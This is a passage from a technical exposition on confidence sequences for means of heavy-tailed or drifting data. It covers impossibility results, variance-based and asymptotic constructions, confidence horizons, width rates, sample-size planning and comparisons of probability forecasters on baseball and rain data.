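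Suppose storm damage in a town is zero on most days, but each day has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flood that costs €1 billion. The expected damage is €10,000 a day. With probability 99%, the first 1,000 days pass without a flood, and the record is the same as in a town that never floods. If the flood cost €100 billion, the expected damage would be €1 million a day, and the record would still almost certainly be 1,000 zeros. For any finite upper limit that a method computes from those zeros, a costly enough flood would put the true mean above it, and the method would then give too low a limit with probability 99%.

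The same argument works for any other record. Take any distribution of daily values and, with probability 1 in 100,000 each day, replace the value with a fixed, enormous number. A 1,000-day record has a 99% chance of being unchanged, but we can move the mean wherever we like by choosing the number. An interval that covers the new mean with probability 95% must also contain it at least 94% of the time under the original distribution. This holds for every possible mean, so the interval can't be short. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, summarize it as showing that a bounded confidence interval for a mean is impossible without some restriction on the distribution.

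A bound on the variance limits how much a rare event that hasn't yet occurred can contribute to the mean. If the event has probability p each day and the observation is zero on all other days, a standard deviation of at most σ keeps the mean at or below σ√(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.003σ for p = 1/100,000. More generally, if the expected value of |X|^k is at most v, the event contributes at most v^(1/k) · p^(1 − 1/k) to the mean. This limit shrinks with p for any k above 1. For k = 1 it is v however rare the event is, so a bound on the average size of the observations isn't enough.

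### A known variance or a known proxy

With a known bound σ² on the conditional variance, exact coverage at every sample size is possible. The best of the three constructions in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* passes each observation through a function that grows only logarithmically:

φ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and φ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0

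Since exp{φ(x)} is at most 1 + x + x²/2, exp{φ(λ(X − m))} has expected value at most 1 + λ²σ²/2 when m is the true conditional mean. Multiplying it by exp(−λ²σ²/2) therefore gives a valid factor for Ville's inequality. With λ = 0.1, an observation 1,000 units above m adds only 8.5 to the exponent, whereas without φ it would add 100. In simulations with normal data, the resulting intervals were about as narrow as the best ones that assume sub-Gaussian tails.

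This construction needs a constant mean, because the conditional means sit inside φ and don't combine into a sum. A simpler construction in the same paper uses an inequality of Dubins and Savage and covers a weighted average of the conditional means, with weights λ_i. If every λ_i equals the same λ, that average is μ_t itself, and the half-width is

(2/α − 1 + λ²σ²t) / (λt)

At t = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the best λ gives a half-width of 0.39σ. The normal mixture, which needs the stronger sub-Gaussian assumption, gives 0.096σ if its variance proxy is σ². An analyst who knows only a variance bound and wants to allow for drift therefore gets an interval about four times as wide.

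The normal mixture itself has a different weakness. It works for unbounded data if the analyst knows a number s such that the surprises are sub-Gaussian with variance proxy s², but its width depends on s even when the true standard deviation σ is much smaller. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, remove most of this dependence. For each λ between −1/(5s) and 1/(5s), they use the supermartingale

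exp{λS_t − (λ²/2)(Q_t + s²H_t) − (t − H_t)s³|λ|³}

where Q_t is the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean and H_t = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. We saw with the flash floods that a penalty of λ²/2 times the observed squares is slightly too small. Here the cubic term makes up the difference. It becomes negligible beside the quadratic term as λ shrinks, and large samples call for small λ, so s eventually drops out of the leading term of the width. Combining many values of λ gives a confidence sequence whose half-width approaches σ√(2 log log t / t) for independent draws from one distribution. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no interval centred on the sample mean can have a smaller constant.

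The table shows half-widths at the 95% level for normal data with s = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Method | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada | 0.333 | 0.076 | 0.0194 |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 1 | 0.327 | 0.114 | 0.0390 |
| Normal mixture, ρ tuned to each sample size | 0.304 | 0.096 | 0.0304 |
| Limiting formula, σ√(2 log log t / t) | 0.087 | 0.031 | 0.0105 |

Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada report that their interval is half as wide as the mixture in the second row at t = 10,000. But that mixture uses ρ = 1, which works best at about eight observations. Their interval is only 36% narrower than a mixture tuned for 10,000. If the proxy is exact, so that σ = s, their interval is 13% wider than the tuned mixture. Even at t = 10,000, their interval is almost twice as wide as the limiting formula gives.

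The paper assumes a constant conditional mean and explicitly does not claim coverage for an average of varying ones. The restriction seems avoidable for this sequence. The key inequality holds for squares taken around any predictable centre, much like the guesses in the empirical Bernstein proof. The proof still holds with each day's own conditional mean in place of the constant one, and S_t is still ΣX_i − tμ_t. Drift would widen the interval, because Q_t would also include the movement of the mean. A second version in the paper replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a known bound on a central moment of any order above two. This version does need a constant mean, because its supermartingale has the candidate mean inside the squares.

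All these intervals keep exact coverage and upper and lower limits, but the analyst must supply σ, s or a moment bound from outside the data. The data can't confirm such a number because, as in the flood example, a record of 1,000 zeros is compatible with any variance.

### Asymptotic confidence sequences

The textbook interval avoids this problem because it is only meant to have approximate coverage in large samples. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, relax confidence sequences in the same way. They call the intervals X̄_t ± W_t an asymptotic confidence sequence if there is an exact confidence sequence X̄_t ± W*_t, usually unknown, for which W*_t / W_t tends to 1 with probability one.

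Their main example uses the normal mixture's formula from the section on known ranges, with V = tσ̂_t² instead of t/4, where σ̂_t² is the variance estimated from the first t observations. If daily damage has a sample standard deviation of €12,000 over 1,000 days, and ρ is chosen for that sample size, the 95% half-width is about €1,150, compared with €740 for the textbook interval.

The proof of this formula uses a strong approximation, a type of result that János Komlós, Péter Major and Gábor Tusnády developed in the 1970s. The central limit theorem isn't enough, because it describes the sum S_t at one sample size, while Ville's inequality concerns the whole path. For independent draws with slightly more than two finite moments, one can construct a random walk with normal steps alongside the data. With probability one, the gap between this walk and S_t/σ becomes negligible compared with √t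 as t grows. Ville's inequality gives an exact boundary for the normal walk, and adding the gap to that boundary gives an exact confidence sequence for the data. Nobody can compute this sequence, because the size of the gap is unknown, but after division by t the gap shrinks to zero faster than the half-width does.

A similar approximation by Volker Strassen covers dependent observations with changing means, and the interval above then follows μ_t. This version has three conditions:

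- The sum of the conditional variances grows without limit.
- The tails are light enough, for which it is sufficient that some conditional central moment of order above two stays bounded and the variances don't shrink towards zero.
- The estimate σ̂_t² divided by the average conditional variance tends to 1.

None of these conditions requires the analyst to know a number in advance, and the variance need not settle down to a fixed value.

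The analyst gives up guaranteed coverage at any particular sample size. In the town with rare floods, the method's conditions hold, yet after 1,000 zeros the estimated variance is zero and the interval is far too short to reach €10,000. The approximation becomes good only after many floods, so it is also risky for comparing forecasts of rare extremes.

The definition also barely constrains α. Waudby-Smith and colleagues rejected a simpler definition, which required only that the chance of a miss after day m be at most α in the limit of large m. Even a 50% confidence sequence would meet that requirement, because its chance of a miss after day m tends to zero. But their own definition has a similar gap. In the normal mixture's formula, the logarithm of t eventually dominates the term that contains α, so the ratio of the 50% half-width to the 95% half-width tends to 1. The 50% interval therefore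 also counts as a 95% asymptotic confidence sequence.

### Confidence horizons

One can close this gap by tuning the interval to the first look, at m observations, and then letting m grow. The chance of ever missing from m onwards can then approach exactly α. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, use this kind of guarantee and add a last look, at Δm observations:

P(μ_t ∈ C_t for every t from m to Δm) → 1 − α as m → ∞

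Setting Δ = 1 gives the textbook guarantee, and Δ = ∞ gives the guarantee of an asymptotic confidence sequence. A finite Δ suits studies that must end, such as a trial with a fixed budget or a forecasting contest with a closing date.

The simplest confidence horizon has the textbook form X̄_t ± c · σ̂_t/√t with a larger constant. The constant c is the 1 − α quantile of the maximum of |W(s)|/√s for s between 1 and Δ, where W is a Brownian motion and Δ is the ratio of the sample size at the last look to that at the first. At the 95% level, c is 1.96 for Δ = 1, about 2.52 for Δ = 2, 2.64 for Δ = 3 and 2.85 for Δ = 10. At a given confidence level, c depends only on Δ, so a window from 1,000 to 2,000 observations needs the same constant as one from 10,000 to 20,000.

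The half-width can instead be proportional to σ̂_t/t, which makes it wider at the start of the window and narrower at the end. The two shapes are continuous counterparts of the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming rules, which clinical trials use for a few planned interim looks. The next table gives 95% half-widths as multiples of σ̂_t/√t for a window from 1,000 to 2,000 observations.

| Method | t = 1,000 | t = 2,000 | Valid after 2,000? |
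|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval (one look only) | 1.96 | 1.96 | No |
| Confidence horizon, proportional to σ̂_t/√t | 2.52 | 2.52 | No |
| Confidence horizon, proportional to σ̂_t/t | 3.17 | 2.24 | No |
| Asymptotic sequence starting at 1,000 | 2.80 | 2.92 | Yes |
| Normal mixture with estimated variance, tuned to 1,000 | 3.04 | 3.06 | Yes |

The asymptotic sequence in the fourth row uses a boundary of Robbins, √((7.8 + log(t/m))/t) times σ̂_t. Ending the window at 2,000 observations, instead of leaving it open, narrows the interval by 10% at the start of the window and 13% at the end, or by 23% at the end with the second shape. The first look must still come late enough for the approximation to hold. In simulations with skewed data on a bounded range, Mathis and Waudby-Smith found that this took about 100 observations. They also simulated an experiment with six treatments and a window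 from 500 to 1,500 participants. The confidence horizons separated the best two treatments at about 800 participants, while the asymptotic confidence sequences did not separate them by the end of the window.

The guarantee extends to the running mean of dependent observations, but the average conditional variance must converge to a positive number, which asymptotic confidence sequences don't require. Drift also complicates the variance estimate σ̂_t². In the earlier series, the conditional mean is 0.3 for 500 days and then 0.7 for 500, and each outcome is 0.1 above or below that mean. The ordinary sample variance is 0.05, five times the true conditional variance of 0.01, because it counts the shift as noise. Half the average squared difference between successive outcomes is about 0.0101, since only one of the 999 differences contains the shift. Using this estimate instead cuts the half-width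 by more than half. It works when the mean moves slowly compared with the day-to-day noise. If the mean jumped every day, successive differences could overstate the variance even more than the ordinary formula.

### A lower limit for heavy-tailed losses

In the flood example, only the upper limit was impossible. Damage is never negative, so an unseen flood can raise the mean but can't lower it, and a lower limit remains valid. Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, builds such a limit for nonnegative observations with no bound on their size. He assumes that each conditional mean p_i is at most 1, which the analyst can arrange by rescaling if some bound on the means is known. With a predictable guess X̂_i between 0 and 1 and a constant λ from 0 up to 1, the process is

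exp{λ Σ(X̂_i − p_i)} · Π(1 + λ(X_i − X̂_i))

This is a supermartingale by the last step of the empirical Bernstein proof, which here doesn't need Fan's inequality before it. As in that proof, the mean may drift. For a single λ below 1, Ville's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − α at all times,

μ_t > (1/t) · ΣX̂_i + [Σ log(1 + λ(X_i − X̂_i)) − log(1/α)] / (λt)

Omitting Fan's inequality makes the limit at least as high as the empirical Bernstein one for the same λ and guesses, and the difference is large when there are outliers. For example, if λ = 0.1 and one of 1,000 observations is 100 above its guess, this outlier lowers the empirical Bernstein limit by 0.44 compared with an observation equal to its guess, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. By the same comparison, it raises Mineiro's limit by 0.024.

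A single λ leaves a permanent gap between the lower limit and μ_t, so Mineiro averages over many values of λ. The gap then shrinks to zero even if the variance is infinite, provided that some moment of order q above 1 is finite, and the analyst needn't know q. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap shrinks like t^(−(q−1)/q), so with q = 1.5 halving it takes eight times as much data, instead of the four times needed when the variance is finite. In one simulation with infinite variance, a single large value after about 100,000 observations erased all the empirical Bernstein limit's progress, and such resets would recur forever. Mineiro's limit kept rising towards the mean.

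A lower limit can show that expected damage exceeds a budget, but not that an insurer's premiums are high enough. An upper limit is available when the problem has a hidden bound. For example, a company may want to use data collected under an old policy for choosing actions to estimate how a new one would have performed. It multiplies each reward R, between 0 and 1, by a weight W that corrects for how often the old policy chose the action that earned it. The weights can be enormous, but they are nonnegative and average 1. Therefore E[WR] = 1 − E[W(1 − R)], and a lower limit for E[W(1 − R)] gives an upper limit for E[WR].

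### Bands for the running distribution

Another option is to stop estimating the mean. Whether damage on a given day stays at or below €10,000 is a yes-or-no outcome, however heavy the tail. The running average of its conditional probabilities is therefore an ordinary bounded target, and the drift-proof methods of the earlier sections apply. Mineiro and Howard, in *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, cover all thresholds v at once. Their target is the running conditional distribution

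F_t(v) = (1/t) · Σ_{i≤t} P(X_i ≤ v | F_{i−1})

where F_{i−1} inside the probability is still the record of the past.

For observations between 0 and 1, the method places grids of 2, 4, 8, 16 and more points on the interval. It gives a grid with 2^d points a share α/(d(d + 1)) of the error, split equally among the points, and these shares add up to α. At each grid point it computes an upper confidence sequence for F_t. Since F_t(v) can't decrease as v rises, an upper limit at any grid point above v is also an upper limit at v. For v = 0.3, the nearest points above v in the first four grids are 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and the method uses whichever limit is lowest. Lower limits come from grid points below v in the same way.

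The margin grows slowly as the grid gets finer. Each point on the tenth grid gets an error probability of α/112,640. With a straight-line boundary tuned to 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, this raises the one-sided margin from 0.039 for a single threshold to 0.086. An extension covers the whole real line, and the extra width it adds grows only logarithmically with the size of v.

Coverage holds under any dependence and any drift, but the band may not narrow. If the outcomes concentrate in an ever smaller part of the interval, every fixed grid eventually becomes too coarse to tell them apart. No method can avoid this in general. Mineiro and Howard prove that the band narrows if the running distribution has a density with a fixed upper bound. The analyst does not need to know the bound.

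The band gives quantiles of the running distribution and the frequency of losses above any threshold, but doesn't bound the mean. After 1,000 days without damage, the constant-stake method of the previous section, with a very large γ, puts the running probability of any damage below 0.003. A flood with that probability could still cost any amount, so the bound on the probability puts no upper limit on the expected damage.

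## How the width falls with the number of observations

The width of a fixed-time interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many observations. A confidence sequence has to narrow slightly more slowly, by an amount that depends on the construction. The limiting rate is often a poor guide to which interval is narrowest after a thousand observations.

### The iterated-logarithm floor

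For independent draws with standard deviation σ, the law of the iterated logarithm describes the largest errors that the sample mean keeps making:

σ√(2 log log t / t)

With probability one, the distance between X̄_t and μ exceeds 99% of this value at infinitely many sample sizes, and after some point it never exceeds 101% of it. If a confidence sequence centred at the sample mean had a half-width that stayed below 99% of this value, it would be certain to miss μ eventually, so its coverage would be zero. The same is true of any other fraction below one.

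The double logarithm comes from counting nearly independent chances to make an error. The standardized error, √t(X̄_t − μ)/σ, hardly changes between t = 1,000 and t = 1,001, but once the sample has grown several times over, the error is close to a fresh draw from a normal distribution. The number of these draws up to time t is proportional to log t. The largest of k independent standard normal values is about √(2 log k), so the largest standardized error up to time t is about √(2 log log t).

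This multiple of σ/√t rises very slowly, from 1.97 at t = 1,000 to 2.29 at a million and 2.58 at a trillion, while the textbook interval uses 1.96 at every sample size. The floor applies only in the long run, so a sequence may be narrower than it at some sample sizes if it is wider at others.

Requiring exact coverage widens an interval even when the data are examined only once. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* compares fixed-time intervals for bounded data by the limit of √n times their width. At the 95% level, the limiting half-width is 2.72σ/√n for Bernstein's inequality, which requires a known σ, and 2.96σ/√n for the empirical version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009. The betting interval does not require a known σ, and its limiting half-width is at most 2.72σ/√n.

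### Limiting half-widths

Chugg and Ramdas worked out limits for the main closed-form sequences, assuming independent draws from one distribution. In the table, u is the expected value of ψ_E(|X − μ|), and "swapped-variable" is their own construction, which replaces λ with the forecast error.

| Construction | Must σ be known? | Limiting half-width | Follows a drifting mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mixture | Yes | σ√(log t / t) | Yes |
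| Stitched Bernstein | Yes | σ√(2 log log t / t) | Yes |
| Stitched empirical Bernstein | No | σ√(2 log log t / t) | Yes |
| Plug-in empirical Bernstein | No | σ√(log(2/α) · log t / (8t)) · (1 + log log t) | No |
| Swapped-variable mixture | No | √(2u · log t / t) | Yes |
| Swapped-variable, stitched | No | 2√(u · log log t / t) | Yes |

When the analyst knows only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the normal mixture has to use σ = 1/2. No single bound reaches the limits given for the stitched bounds, because those limits require η and s to approach 1. With the usual η = 2 and s = 1.4, the constant in the two stitched Bernstein rows is 1.70 instead of √2 ≈ 1.41.

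The first entry comes from setting V = σ²t in the normal mixture's half-width. For large t, V + ρ is close to σ²t and log t dominates the logarithm, so the half-width approaches σ√(log t / t), which does not depend on α or ρ.

Howard and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the mixture affects the limit only through f(0), its density at λ = 0. For a one-sided bound with error α, the boundary approaches √(V · log(V/(2πα²f(0)²))). The gamma-exponential mixture meets their conditions, so it also reaches σ√(log t / t), without requiring σ to be known. Chugg and Ramdas leave open how to design a sequence with that limit. The gamma-exponential mixture is one such sequence, but its endpoints have to be found numerically, so the question remains open for intervals with a formula.

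The plug-in entry takes more work. Write L = log(2/α) and assume that the variance estimate has settled at σ². The stakes are then

λ_i = √(2L / (σ² · i · log(i + 1)))

The half-width is L plus the accumulated penalty, divided by the sum of the stakes. For small stakes, ψ_E(λ) is close to λ²/2, so the penalty is about (σ²/2)Σλ_i². We need two sums:

- The derivative of 2√(t/log t) is close to 1/√(t log t). The stakes therefore add up to about (2/σ) · √(2L · t/log t).
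- The derivative of log log t is 1/(t log t). The squared stakes therefore add up to about (2L/σ²) · log log t, and the penalty is about L · log log t.

Dividing L(1 + log log t) by the sum of the stakes gives

σ√(L · log t / (8t)) · (1 + log log t)

The last factor grows extremely slowly, from 2.93 at t = 1,000 to 3.63 at t = 1,000,000. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that log log t is only about 5.2 when t is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. The summary table in Chugg and Ramdas leaves out the 1, which makes no difference in the limit but makes the width at t = 1,000 a third smaller.

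The full formula is also inaccurate at that sample size. For a fair coin with α = 0.05, it gives a half-width of 0.083, while the interval's actual half-width is about 0.061. The formula adds width to account for very large early stakes, but the method never stakes more than 1/2.

For the swapped-variable mixture, √(2u) replaces σ. The two are nearly equal when outcomes stay close to their mean. For the earlier draws with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.068, √(2u) is about 4% larger than σ. It is 24% larger for a fair coin, 80% larger for an event with probability 0.1, and 2.7 times as large for the floods with probability 0.01, because ψ_E gives so much weight to rare large errors.

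### How fast the stakes should shrink

Large stakes make the sum in the denominator of the plug-in calculation grow faster, but they also increase the penalty sum in the numerator. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compare several schedules on this basis. The table omits constant factors but includes doubly logarithmic factors, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat as constants.

| Stake in round i | Sum of stakes | Sum of squared stakes | Half-width |
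|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i | log t | 1 | 1/log t |
| √(log i / i) | √(t log t) | (log t)² | (log t)^(3/2) / √t |
| 1/√i | √t | log t | log t / √t |
| 1/√(i log i) | √(t/log t) | log log t | √(log t / t) · log log t |
| 1/√(i log i · log log i) | √(t/(log t · log log t)) | log log log t | √(log t · log log t / t) · log log log t |

With stakes of 1/i the penalty stays bounded, but the gambler soon bets so little that new observations have little effect. For a single sample size t, the best constant stake is proportional to 1/√t. Staking 1/√i in every round i, however, makes the sum of the squared stakes grow like log t. The extra logarithm in the recommended schedule, 1/√(i log i), reduces that growth to log log t. The last schedule reduces it one step further, but the gain is too small for any experiment to detect.

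All of these schedules give intervals that narrow more slowly than the iterated-logarithm rate, √(log log t / t). Betting can reach that rate if the gambler divides the first dollar among infinitely many constant stakes, one for each epoch, as in a stitched bound. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove this by comparing the bets with the known-range lines, so the constant in their result depends on the range instead of on σ.

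### Simulated widths

Chugg and Ramdas simulated three distributions with a constant mean, using α = 0.05 and κ = 0.25. The plug-in interval was narrower until roughly 500 to 1,000 observations, depending on the distribution, and the swapped-variable interval was narrower after that. The formulas give a similar crossing point for a fair coin, with both half-widths at about 0.061 when t = 1,000. At t = 10,000, the half-widths are 0.024 for the plug-in interval and 0.021 for the swapped-variable interval. The crossing can come later when outcomes vary less, at about 2,200 observations if each outcome is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability.

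The stitched empirical Bernstein interval was the widest of the three in every simulation. Chugg and Ramdas expect its better rate to show only beyond a million observations, but this too depends heavily on the distribution. For a fair coin, the formulas imply that the stitched interval becomes narrower than their mixture somewhere between 20,000 and 30,000 tosses, because √(2u) is so much larger than σ. For outcomes of 0.4 or 0.6, this takes more than 100 million observations. As of December 2025, they described their mixture as the tightest closed-form sequence they had found for a drifting mean at sample sizes up to about a million, but the fair coin is an exception.

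Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compared sequences on four kinds of data: yes-or-no outcomes with high or low variance, and continuous outcomes that were evenly spread or concentrated. They averaged each result over five random draws. Along with the exponential methods, they tested a sequence by Kuchibhotla and Zheng that combines stitching with an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus, which bounds the tail of a sum by comparing it with a sum of two-valued variables. They report that betting did best on all four kinds of data. Its advantage was large for skewed data with low variance, such as the draws with mean 0.25 mentioned above. For a fair coin, the hedged betting interval only roughly matched the plug-in Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals.

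### Why quiet, skewed data favour betting

Low variance requires large bets, but the exponential methods cap λ at c, whereas a hedged bet can be as large as c/m.

Suppose each outcome is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and the gambler bets against m = 0.48. Under the usual cap of c/m with c = 1/2, the hedged method can stake 1.04, and the logarithm of its capital then grows by 0.0154 a round. The logarithm of the exponential process, with λ = 0.5 and a perfect guess of the mean, grows by 0.0081 a round, so that process takes almost twice as long to exclude the same candidate. For a fair coin, the best stakes soon fall far below 1/2, so being allowed to stake more than 1/2 doesn't help.

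Skewness matters because the maximum bet differs between the two limits of a betting interval. When most outcomes lie near zero, the candidate means m below the sample mean are small, so the maximum bet against them, 1/m, is large. In the flood example, the universal portfolio's lower limit is 0.0024, and the gambler can bet up to 417 against it. The exponential methods use the same penalty in both directions.

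The logarithm of the betting factor also has a third-order term whose sign depends on whether the outcome is above or below the candidate mean. If y is the outcome minus the candidate mean, this logarithm is λy − λ²y²/2 + λ³y³/3 plus smaller terms. In the logarithm of the exponential factor, the third term is −λ³y²/3 whatever the sign of y. The betting factor's logarithm is therefore larger by about λ³y²(1 + y)/3, and the difference is largest for outcomes far above the candidate. The difference is tiny when λ is small, as it is for a coin after the first few hundred tosses.

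### Sample size, variance, error level and guesses

The limiting rates overstate how many more observations it takes to halve an interval's width. Starting from 1,000 observations, halving the width would take 4.4 times as many under √(log log t / t), 4.9 times as many under √(log t / t) and 5.8 times as many under the plug-in formula. For the normal mixture with ρ = 31.5, the factor is 4.3, close to the factor of 4 for a fixed-time interval. It stays this low because most of the logarithm in the mixture's formula still comes from α at these sample sizes.

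The effect of α fades slowly. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 widens this mixture by 18% at t = 1,000 and by 10% at t = 1,000,000. The same change widens the plug-in interval by about 20% at any large sample size, because its stakes depend on α. Stakes that ignore α would remove it from the limit, but its influence would fade only as fast as 1/log log t. For the swapped-variable mixture with α = 0.01, Chugg and Ramdas estimate that the α term adds about a ninth to the half-width at a million observations, but their formula for the squared ratio of the half-width to its limit, 1 + 2 log(1/α)/log t, makes the half-width 29% larger than the limit.

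With many observations, the width of a variance-adaptive interval is nearly proportional to σ, so cutting σ from 0.5 to 0.1 should reduce the sample needed for a given width by a factor of about 25. The reduction is often smaller in practice because part of the empirical Bernstein boundary doesn't shrink with the variance.

A poor predictable guess acts like extra variance. If the guess is always wrong by b, the limiting half-width is proportional to √(σ² + b²). A single shift in the mean has a temporary effect. In the earlier series whose mean moves from 0.3 to 0.7, guessing the mean of all earlier outcomes adds at most 80 to V̂_t in total. V̂_t is about five times its ideal value on day 1,000, 1.8 times on day 10,000 and 1.08 times on day 100,000.

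### Planning for a half-width of 0.02

Below, we calculate how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the mean to within 0.02 at the 95% level. We assume outcomes of 0 or 1 with equal probability for σ = 0.5, and outcomes of 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability for σ = 0.1. We take the sample mean to be exactly 0.5. The methods that need guesses use the true mean as their guess, and the two that need a variance to set their stakes use the true variance with c = 1/2. We tune the normal and gamma-exponential mixtures to the sample size at which they reach the target, and use κ = 0.25 for the swapped-variable interval.

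| Method | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | Follows a drifting mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval (one look, approximate) | 2,400 | 97 | – |
| Hoeffding interval (one look) | 4,610 | 4,610 | – |
| Known-range normal mixture | 5,760 | 5,760 | Yes |
| Known-range stitched bound | 11,000 | 11,000 | Yes |
| Gamma-exponential mixture | 6,060 | 530 | Yes |
| Stitched empirical Bernstein, closed form | 12,700 | 1,640 | Yes |
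| Swapped-variable mixture | 11,200 | 600 | Yes |
| Plug-in empirical Bernstein | 15,100 | 460 | No |
| Hedged betting | 18,000 | 260 | No |
| Universal portfolio, from its regret bound | 10,200 | 320 | No |

The hedged method needs the most observations for the coin (σ = 0.5) and the fewest for the quiet series (σ = 0.1) because its early stakes are large. Those stakes pay off from the first round on the quiet series, but they are far too large for the coin when the gap is 0.02. The first ten cut the account that bets against 0.48 to about a quarter of its value, and the gambler then spends thousands of rounds winning that money back with small stakes.

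When the mean may drift, the gamma-exponential mixture is the best choice in this example unless the variance is known to be near its maximum. It needs 5% more observations than the known-range mixture for the coin, but less than a tenth as many for the quiet series.

The tuning need not be exact. Tuned to about 1,000 observations, the known-range mixture would have reached the target after 6,330 instead of 5,760. The default κ adds more observations for the coin. Reducing it to 0.043, which suits the target, would lower the swapped-variable figure from 11,200 to about 8,900. A straight-line boundary tuned to the target would reach it after 4,610 observations, as the one-look Hoeffding interval does.

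For the quiet series, the swapped-variable figure of 600 comes from the exact interval, because the closed formula isn't valid until observation 940. The gamma-exponential figure is sensitive to errors in the guesses. If they are always off by 0.1, V̂_t doubles and the figure rises from 530 to about 760 observations. Someone planning a real study should allow for such errors and for error in σ, which is also a guess at the planning stage.

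### Lower bounds on the width

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* gives a lower bound on the width of every valid interval for independent draws on [0, 1]. To see why such a bound exists, suppose the data come from either a distribution P with mean μ or a distribution Q with mean m. An interval that was always shorter than the distance from μ to m could never contain both means, so checking whether it contains μ would distinguish P from Q with error probability at most α either way. But n observations can't distinguish two distributions that well unless n times their relative entropy is large enough.

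For the closest such Q, the relative entropy is the KL_inf of the section on betting. The bound says that an interval of full width w requires

n · KL_inf ≥ (1 − α) log(1 − α) + (1 − 2α) log(1/α)

where m is a distance w from μ, in whichever direction makes the requirement stricter. For α = 0.05 the right-hand side is 2.65. When m is close to μ, KL_inf is about (m − μ)²/(2σ²), so the half-width can't be less than about 1.15σ/√n.

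In the planning example, where the full width is 0.04, the bound requires at least 825 observations for the coin and 42 for the quiet series. Even the textbook interval, which allows only one look at the data and has only approximate coverage, needs more than twice as many. The bound is therefore far below the number of observations that any known method needs.

The same paper proves that the width of a fixed-time betting interval is at most twice an expression of the same form, with log(1/α) plus a term of order log n in place of 2.65. Both bounds depend on the distribution through KL_inf, which reflects its skewness and range as well as its variance. The paper reports that no earlier interval had such a guarantee. However, the logarithmic term is not small at ordinary sample sizes. For the universal portfolio, the corresponding term is the regret, which is 4.0 at t = 1,000, compared with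 3.0 for log(1/α).

Comparing the widths of confidence sequences at a single sample size would be unfair, because one can always tune a rival sequence to be narrower at that size. The paper instead defines the effective width after n observations as the smallest w for which the interval needs, on average, at most n observations to become narrower than w. The effective width also has a lower bound based on KL_inf, and the betting sequence matches it up to the same factor of 2 and a logarithmic term.

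This bound concerns how soon a sequence can reach one chosen precision, and an analyst may tune the sequence to that precision. The iterated-logarithm floor applies instead to a sequence that must keep narrowing forever.

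## Comparing two probability forecasters: baseball and rain

Two forecasters who predict the same events can be compared by the difference between their scores on each event. If the scores are bounded, confidence sequences for a drifting mean apply to the average of these differences. Choe and Ramdas developed this application and tried it on simulated outcomes, ten years of baseball games, and rainfall at four airports.

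### Scores and score differences

A scoring rule grades a forecast once we know the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, which for a stated probability p and an outcome y of 0 or 1 is

S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)²

Higher scores are better. If the event's true conditional probability is r, the expected score is 1 − r(1 − r) − (p − r)², which is largest at p = r. Forecasters therefore maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The rule 1 − |p − y| is not proper, because someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.58 for stating 0.7 and 0.70 for stating a probability of 1.

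Let p_i and q_i be the forecasts of A and B for event i. The observed score difference is

d_i = S(p_i, y_i) − S(q_i, y_i) = (p_i − q_i)(2y_i − p_i − q_i)

and its conditional mean is

δ_i = (q_i − r_i)² − (p_i − r_i)²

The term r(1 − r) cancels, so δ_i is positive exactly when A's forecast is closer to the true probability. The target is Δ_t, the average of δ_1 through δ_t, which is the running predictive mean of the score differences.

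Subtracting Δ_t from the observed average and multiplying by t gives the sum of the surprises d_i − δ_i. Once both forecasts are made, only the outcome y_i is still unknown, so each surprise has mean zero given the past and the sum is a martingale. The forecasters may copy each other or change their methods at any time, and r_i may even depend on both forecasts.

The 2019 World Series is a small example. The table shows the probability of a Washington Nationals win according to FiveThirtyEight, a website that published statistical forecasts, and betting odds.

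| Game | FiveThirtyEight | Betting odds | Did the Nationals win? | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.349 | Yes | +0.038 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.377 | Yes | +0.040 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.410 | No | −0.110 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 0.507 | No | −0.088 |
| 5 | 0.373 | 0.337 | No | −0.026 |
| 6 | 0.405 | 0.374 | Yes | +0.038 |
| 7 | 0.485 | 0.431 | Yes | +0.059 |

FiveThirtyEight gave the Nationals a higher chance of winning than the odds implied before every game, and the Nationals won the series. But FiveThirtyEight's average score was 0.007 lower than that of the odds, because its two largest disagreements with the odds came before games the Nationals lost. Seven games are far too few to judge by, since even a range-based mixture tuned to t = 7 would have a half-width above 1, the largest difference possible.

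### Ten thousand rounds with sudden changes

In their main simulation, Choe and Ramdas drew 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes. The probability of a yes stayed near 0.5 for the first 2,000 rounds and then switched between about 0.8 and 0.2 every 2,000 rounds. They compared two deliberately erratic forecasters. One was ahead on average between rounds 2,000 and 6,000 and the other was ahead after that, so Δ_t changed sign.

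Choe and Ramdas compared four 95% intervals for Δ_t:

- a range-based sequence;
- the empirical Bernstein sequence, with the average of earlier score differences as its guess;
- an asymptotic confidence sequence;
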